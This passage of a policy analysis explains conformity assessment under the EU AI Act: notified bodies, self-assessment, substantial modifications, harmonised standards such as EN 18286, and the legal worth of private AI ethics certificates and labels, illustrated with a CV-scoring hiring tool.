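An assessor applies to its country's notifying authority, which checks its independence, staff and procedures and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. A new Annex XIV lists codes that show what each assessor is competent to assess, with 11 for regulated products, three for biometrics and eight for types of technology. The stadium system would need an assessor with the codes for remote biometric identification and for AI that processes images and video. The codes should help prevent a specialist in medical software from certifying a face-recognition system it does not understand.

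The amendments also reduce paperwork without relaxing the requirements. A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment, as long as the product law provides for this. Bodies already designated under that law can use the same procedure. A body designated under several of the product laws has to apply only once for the AI Act, and the result covers all of them.

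In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) identify gaps in the rules and examine how a system's assessment procedure affects the requirements for its assessors. For example, the temporary arrangement for product assessors relies on earlier checks against four paragraphs of the AI Act's article on notified bodies, while a full designation also covers the article's other requirements, including confidentiality and insurance.

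The number of notified bodies now designated under the AI Act is unconfirmed but probably very small. The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's NANDO database lists the bodies that have been notified. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA announced that it was the first organisation authorised to assess high-risk biometric systems, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. The article describes an accreditation, which does not by itself make a company a notified body.

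Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation of its members might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess every affected device. The association represents the companies that would do this work, and it made its estimate before anyone could test the single application. But even if the estimate is several months too pessimistic, a shortage of designated bodies would hurt manufacturers, because they cannot sell a device that needs a certificate until it has one.

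### Monitoring and substantial modifications

After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse information on how the system performs throughout its life. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. For the CV-scoring vendor, useful monitoring would include tracking interview rates by group at each large employer, which could reveal gaps like those among pymetrics' applicants.

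Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by a hiring tool can count even if nobody is physically harmed. Such a breach is much harder to detect than a physical injury, and a vendor that never asks employers for their data may not learn of it.

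A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee or plan and that affects the system's compliance. A change to the intended purpose also counts. These examples apply the definition to the CV-scoring tool:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the colour of the results page | No |
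| The vendor retrains the model every month, within limits that it planned and documented in the first assessment | No |
| The vendor replaces the model with a different type that it did not plan for, and accuracy falls for older applicants | Yes |
| The vendor starts selling the tool to help employers decide whom to dismiss | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
| An employer retrains the tool on its own staff records, in a way that the vendor did not plan and that affects compliance | Yes, and the employer becomes the provider |

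The exception for planned changes is sensible, because a new assessment every month would be impractical, but providers could describe their plans too broadly. The documentation must explain the planned changes and how the system will remain compliant, so "we may retrain the model" should not be enough. Under internal control, the provider makes this judgement itself. A provider with a notified body must tell that body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment.

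An employer that becomes the provider may lack the information it needs, so the amended Article 25 requires the original vendor to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is more relevant to a general text-analysis program than to a tool the vendor already sells for hiring.

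### Arguments for and against self-assessment

The Act's recitals justify limiting outside assessment, at least at first, on the grounds that AI systems pose different kinds of risk and existing certifiers mostly know product safety. Wider outside assessment could also cause long delays. If 2,000 systems for hiring and education needed certificates, and ten notified bodies could each assess 40 a year, the last provider would wait five years, and good products might reach customers no sooner than bad ones. Providers also know their own systems best and can find and repair faults during development.

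A provider that assesses its own system is still regulated. It must produce a file that an authority can demand and sign a declaration that could later be used against it. Authorities can test the system, order corrections or take it off the market. They can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps.

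The main objection to self-assessment is that the company with the most to gain from a favourable result decides whether its product passes. TRUSTe's experience with websites' self-assessments gives reason for concern. Fines also matter only if an authority is likely to investigate, and New York City's experience shows that a legal duty can achieve little when the authority waits for complaints. A small vendor with a turnover of €10 million would face a maximum fine of €300,000. If it had only a 1% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most €3,000, much less than the cost of rebuilding a biased model.

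Hiring software is a difficult case for the EU's approach because rejected applicants have trouble noticing discrimination and the employer may not look for it. Internal control would be easier to defend if authorities regularly chose systems at random and repeated some of the vendor's tests, as the researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. The Act lets authorities request documents and data, but it sets no minimum number of random checks.

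### PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

A notified body would not remove every risk either. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that carried the CE marking. Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system from 1997. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted ordering staff to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland's auditors, and a French court sentenced him to prison for fraud.

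TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced each visit in advance. It did not examine business records or order tests of the implants. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty under the medical-device law of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court also held that the assessment was meant to protect patients, but that when patients could claim damages was a matter for national law.

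National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in a separate case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could be liable to patients if it had broken its duties. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and the highest civil court reopened the case in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, after some women had spent many years in court.

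A dishonest AI provider could try something similar by showing its assessor a clean dataset and training the commercial model on another. The assessor could not detect this from the technical documentation alone, and would have to compare it with training logs, data purchases and the version that customers use. The AI Act's rules are better than those that applied to PIP in one respect, because a notified body must run its own tests when the provider's are unsatisfactory. But none of the periodic audits that Annex VII requires has to be unannounced, whereas EU medical-device law made unannounced audits compulsory after the scandal.

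The AI Act also requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or carries out the assessment itself. National law would again largely determine whether a stadium visitor whom the cameras wrongly identified could claim against the assessor.

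## What a private ethics certificate is worth under the EU AI Act

Suppose the CV-scoring vendor already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management system and a CertifAIEd certificate for the tool when the Act's rules for hiring software start to apply in December 2027. Neither certificate can replace the conformity assessment or create a legal presumption that the tool complies. But the documents behind the certificates can supply evidence for the assessment, and a certificate can show commitments that go beyond the law.

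### Why a certificate cannot replace the assessment

None of the routes in Article 43 lets a provider submit a private certificate instead of an assessment. Hiring tools go through the internal control route, and Article 47, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, makes the provider responsible for the result. If an ISO auditor overlooked a fault in the tool, the provider would still be answerable to the authorities for it.

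A provider that needs an outside assessment must get it from a notified body. A testing company could both sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and work as a notified body, but the certificate would not count as the assessment. Under Article 39, assessors from outside the EU, including American auditors, can do a notified body's work only if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet equivalent requirements.

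A private ethics certificate is not enough to get an AI system onto the market, even in an emergency. Article 46 lets an authority allow a system onto the market before its assessment is complete, for example to protect people's lives, but the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements.

### How a standard gains legal force

Articles 40 to 42 give providers several ways to gain a presumption of conformity, a legal rule under which a system that follows a recognised standard is taken to meet the requirements the standard covers.

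| What the provider has | What authorities presume | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A system that follows a harmonised standard (Article 40) | The system meets the requirements the standard covers | The EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal |
| A system that follows a common specification (Article 41) | The system meets the requirements the specification covers | The European Commission has adopted the specification |
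| Data that reflect the setting where people will use the system (Article 42) | The data suit that setting, as Article 10(4) requires | The provider trained and tested the system on those data |
| A certificate or statement of conformity from an EU cybersecurity scheme (Article 42) | The system meets the cybersecurity requirements it covers | The EU has listed the scheme in its Official Journal |

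The row on data could help the CV-scoring vendor. If it trained and tested the tool on applications for warehouse jobs in Germany, it could claim the presumption when selling to German warehouses, but not to French hospitals. Even in Germany, the presumption would cover only whether the data suited that setting, and the vendor would still have to look for bias.

The row on cybersecurity shows that EU legislators can give legal force to a certificate from a voluntary scheme, but they have not done so for any ethics certificate. An international or private standard creates no presumption of conformity, even if it is stricter than a European one, because the legal effect comes from the listing in the Official Journal. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission confirmed that following a standard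 before its listing gives no presumption.

A presumption mainly changes what the vendor has to prove. Suppose an authority doubts that the tool keeps adequate logs. Without a harmonised standard, the vendor has to explain why its own method meets Article 12. If a listed standard covers logging, the vendor can show that it followed the standard, and the authority has to explain why the tool still falls short. An authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

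Harmonised standards are voluntary. Common specifications are closer to an obligation, because a provider that does not follow one must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission can adopt common specifications only if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, and no suitable one is expected soon. In February 2026 it had no plans to adopt any and was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

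### EN 18286 and the standards still to come

Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. The Commission formally asked them in 2023 to write the standards for high-risk AI, and amended the request in 2025 to match the final Act. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

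So far the EU has listed one of these standards, EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. Standards on other subjects, including risk management, logging and cybersecurity, are still to come.

In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) greatly overstated the standard's effect by announcing that it "changes everything". EN 18286 mainly concerns Article 17, on quality management. A vendor that follows it perfectly has good evidence that its procedures are in order, but no presumption that the CV-scoring tool is accurate or that recruiters can override its scores.

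Some of the publicity also came too early. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), published on 23 July, described the standard as providing a presumption of conformity with the Act. The standard provided none until it was listed nearly three months later, and the presumption still does not cover the whole Act.

The Act's wording also leaves unclear whether a standard can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Article 40(1) grants high-risk systems that presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The 2026 version of Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections, and the Commission has treated Article 17 as something a standard can cover. Authorities will probably accept EN 18286 for that purpose, but a lawyer could still contest it on a literal reading of Article 40(1).

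### How EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as unsuitable for Article 17. The standard was the obvious candidate, since it already existed and companies were getting certificates for it, but the Commission found that it and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in what their management systems are for.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". This effect can be good or bad, and a company judges it against its own objectives. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

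| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help an organisation manage AI responsibly and meet its own objectives | Help a provider meet the Act's requirements for quality management |
| Who can use it | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Risk | The effect of uncertainty | Has to fit the Act's definition, based on harm |
| Legal effect under the Act | None | A presumption for the requirements it covers |

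Suppose the CV-scoring vendor estimates a 2% chance each year that biased scores will cause a scandal costing it €500,000. The expected loss is €10,000 a year, and a repair would cost €50,000. A company thinking only of its own finances might accept that risk. A provider under the Act must also consider the women who lose interviews, even if no scandal follows. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess consequences for individuals and society, so a careful company would consider those women under either the Act or the standard, but the standard leaves it more freedom to decide how much weight to give them.

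The two standards overlap enough for a vendor to reuse much of its work. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, the draft European standard had separate annexes showing how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. A certified vendor could use those annexes to find what is missing and add it.

Certifiers may also sell certificates for EN 18286. These too would be private, and a hiring-software vendor would not need one. The presumption comes from following the standard, so a vendor that follows it without paying a certifier has the same legal position, although it may find it harder to prove that it followed the standard.

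### Standards bodies and fundamental rights

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how these standards were being written. It argued that large technology companies dominated the work and that the public could not see whom the experts represented. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September and pointed out in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that the standards bodies would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

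The tool in the first CV-scoring example would fail a standard that required an impact ratio of at least 0.80, but pass one that required equal error rates. A committee could choose the measure itself or let each provider pick one and defend it. In both cases, the committee or the provider would decide what counts as fair hiring, rather than an elected legislature.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. These demands are sensible for a standard on logging, but in a standard on fairness they push the committee writing it towards one fixed measure, chosen by people whose main expertise may be technical.

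The European Commission replied that translating law into specifications takes technical skill and knowledge of the industry. It also pointed to several safeguards:

- Its officials attend the committee's meetings and advise on the law, without voting or drafting.
- Anyone can comment on a draft during a public consultation.
- The Commission checks each finished standard and can refuse to list it.
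- The European Parliament and member states can object after the listing, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it.

Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses have EU-funded representatives in the work. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU operating grants are modest, averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, and they cover all their standards work, not only AI.

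The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This doesn't settle the complaint about industry influence, because the Commission holds no official statistics on the experts' affiliations, and an independent consultant may have a technology company as a client. It is also hard to tell from the number of experts in each group who writes the text.

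On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. The Ombudsman still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness.

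The Commission has a good answer to the charge that nobody supervises the standards bodies, but its answer on fairness is weaker. It says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's objectives, and when the law doesn't specify a fairness measure, choosing one can look like technical content. The Act allows the Commission to write common specifications if standards neglect fundamental rights, but to use that power it would have to decide what protection is adequate.

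Listing makes a standard easier for the public to obtain. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, and the Commission accepts that it must disclose them. A rejected applicant should therefore be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission, but would still normally have to buy ISO/IEC 42001.

### A certificate as evidence

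An authority would learn little about the CV-scoring tool from a one-page certificate. The file behind it might contain test results, decisions and names, which the vendor could reuse in its technical documentation.

The table assumes that the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the tool and that IEEE's assessors applied all four sets of criteria. If they applied only the accountability criteria, as they did in Vienna, most of the third column would be empty.

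| Legal requirement | ISO/IEC 42001 file | CertifAIEd file | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risk method, impact assessment, approvals | Ethical profile, reasons for the bias limits | Tests of the current version against limits set in advance |
| Data (Article 10) | Procedures for collecting and checking data | Bias tests, reasons for using protected characteristics | Proof that the data represent the intended applicants |
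| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Records of design and testing | Case for Ethics | The complete file that Annex IV requires |
| Logs (Article 12) | Policy on keeping logs | Records that help trace responsibility | Logs that link each score to a software version |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Procedure for informing customers | Explanations of how the tool works | Accuracy figures and known limits for employers |
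| Human oversight (Article 14) | Named people with responsibility | Evidence of who can intervene | A trial showing that recruiters can question and override scores |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Monitoring and security procedures | Some performance results | Tests for errors and attacks, such as hidden text in a CV |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Much of the basic structure | Some governance records | A plan for complying with the Act, and procedures for reporting serious incidents |
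| Declaration, CE marking and registration | Nothing | Nothing | All three |

In the assessment, the ISO/IEC 42001 file helps most with Article 17, while the CertifAIEd file helps more with evidence about the tool. Even with both files, the vendor still has a good deal of testing to do.

Bias results also lose value with age, because they do not show how a retrained model behaves. If the test procedures are still sound, the vendor can reuse them. Results from an American audit are also of limited use. Impact ratios from New York applicants may point to a problem, but they do not show how the tool treats applicants in Lyon.

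The file can also count against the vendor. It may record a gap between qualified men and women that the vendor accepted because it fell within the vendor's own limit. An ISO auditor could approve that paperwork, but an authority could treat the same page as proof that the vendor knew about the gap and sold the tool anyway.

A certificate might still help if the authority decides to impose a fine. The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, requires regulators to consider whether a company followed an approved certification scheme. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for certificates, but authorities do consider the technical and organisational measures a company took, and a vendor can present a working management system as evidence of these. A vendor that bought a certificate and ignored its own procedures may look worse than one with no certificate.

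### capAI: one review for law and ethics

A vendor could avoid some of this duplication by assessing legal and ethical questions together. *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for this, intended to turn ethical principles into criteria that a company could check while preparing for the Act. Mökander and Floridi, who had followed AstraZeneca's audit, both worked on it.

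The procedure produces three documents. The main one is an internal review protocol, which a team follows through a system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. The team records what it did at each stage and who was responsible. The company keeps this document in-house but can show it to an auditor or a regulator.

The summary datasheet contains the information that the provider of a high-risk system must enter in the EU's public database. The external scorecard is optional and describes the system's purpose, the values behind it, its data and its governance for customers and other outsiders.

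For the CV-scoring tool, the internal review would record the gap between qualified women and men and what the vendor did about it. The datasheet would state that the tool evaluates job applicants. The vendor could use the scorecard to explain why it chose equal error rates over equal selection rates, a choice applicants would otherwise have trouble discovering.

This is a better design than a lone certificate, because the public statement comes from the same review as the legal file. But the company carries out the review itself and can decline to publish the scorecard if the answers are embarrassing. An outside auditor could check the documents, but that would bring back the problem of who chooses and pays the auditor.

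capAI is also out of date as a guide to compliance. Floridi and colleagues wrote it for the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. Legislators later added rules on general-purpose AI models and required some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the 2026 amendments brought further changes. A company could still use the five stages to organise its work, but it would have to replace the legal checklist with the current requirements. Following capAI creates no presumption of conformity.

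### Where ethics goes further than conformity

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as inferring workers' emotions for anything other than medical or safety reasons. For most other systems, a provider has to show that it met the applicable requirements, but not that building the system was justified.

Suppose the CV-scoring tool agrees with experienced recruiters 95% of the time, treats women and men equally by the vendor's measure, and comes with excellent instructions. It could pass its conformity assessment, but an ethics auditor could still object that recruiters' past choices are a poor guide to who can do the job, or that nobody should be denied an interview without a person reading their CV. The auditor might recommend giving the tool a smaller role or not using it at all.

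Private certifiers have little reason to tell a vendor to drop a product, since a vendor pays for a CertifAIEd assessment because it wants to sell one. An internal ethics review before development begins is more likely to stop a bad idea because the company has spent less money on it at that point.

Certificates add more for systems that the Act regulates lightly. A chatbot that helps applicants write their CVs would not normally be high-risk. Its provider would generally have to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, but would not need a conformity assessment. An ethics audit could check whether the chatbot gives worse advice to people who write imperfect English, or encourages applicants to exaggerate their qualifications.

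Article 95 provides for voluntary codes of conduct for such cases. The Commission's AI Office and the member states must encourage codes under which providers apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to other systems. Codes can also cover any AI system and go beyond those requirements, with clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress. The subjects include:

- the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI
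- energy use and other environmental effects
- people's understanding of AI
- diverse development teams and the involvement of those affected
- harm to vulnerable people, accessibility for disabled people, and gender equality.

A single company can write its own code of conduct, or an industry association can write one with help from campaigners and academics. Article 95 doesn't require an outside audit, so a weak code could contain little more than statements of good intentions, such as "We value diversity", which a certifier couldn't check. A certificate could make a code more credible if the certifier checked measurable commitments, such as a promise to publish interview rates by sex for each large employer every year.

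An ethics certificate could also be useful for older high-risk systems that are exempt from the assessment. A private audit may be the only outside check such a system gets, so employers buying an older CV-scoring tool have good reason to ask for one.

### Seals that resemble the CE marking

A vendor may put a private ethics seal on a high-risk system next to the CE marking, as long as the seal does not make the CE marking harder to see, read or understand. This condition comes from the general rules on CE marking in Article 30 of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, which Article 48 of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems. The regulation also prohibits marks that are likely to mislead people about the meaning or form of the CE marking.

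The CE marking must also be the only mark attesting that a product meets the EU laws that require the marking. A CertifAIEd logo is therefore acceptable if it clearly refers to IEEE's criteria. A seal reading "EU AI Act Certified" would be very hard to defend, even if a competent auditor had examined the tool. A vendor also cannot put the CE marking on its CV-writing chatbot to make it look safer, because the marking is allowed only on products that EU law requires to carry it.

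### Misleading labels and Directive (EU) 2024/825

Consumer law adds further limits. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from displaying a quality mark without authorisation, or falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. A company that advertises its commitment to a voluntary code can also be acting unlawfully if it breaks a firm, verifiable promise in the code and this is likely to affect consumers' decisions to buy.

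Directive (EU) 2024/825 amended these rules, and the changes have applied since 27 September 2026. The directive mainly targets misleading environmental claims and does not mention AI ethics labels, but it covers any voluntary "sustainability label" that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. Its introductory recitals list respect for human rights, equal treatment and ethical commitments as examples of social characteristics.

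A label that promotes an AI product to consumers as fair or non-discriminatory therefore probably falls under the directive, while a label about protection from hackers probably does not. Privacy labels are harder to classify because privacy is both a human right and a technical feature of the product. These are interpretations of the text, and courts have had little time to test them.

If the directive applies, the label must either be established by a public authority or be based on a certification scheme that meets several conditions. The scheme's requirements must be public, and its owner must have consulted experts and other interested parties. The scheme must be open to every business that can comply, and must provide for suspending or withdrawing the label. A third party independent of both the scheme's owner and the business must monitor compliance.

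A company that designs its own "Ethical AI" badge and puts it on a CV-writing app for job seekers would fail these conditions. CertifAIEd comes much closer but may still not meet them, because IEEE publishes only the top level of its criteria and authorises the certifiers that apply them. Its cheaper "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" label, which does not require full certification, seems more likely to fail.

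The directive also prohibits businesses from presenting something the law requires of every product in a category as a special feature of their own product. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a company selling such a system to consumers could not advertise compliance with the AI Act as a feature that sets it apart.

These consumer rules offer little protection in the CV-scoring example, because the vendor sells to employers. An employer that relied on a false seal could use the EU's separate rules on misleading advertising to businesses, or national contract law. Job applicants are in a weaker position. An employer might display the vendor's seal on its careers page to reassure them, but the directive probably does not cover them because they are not buying anything.
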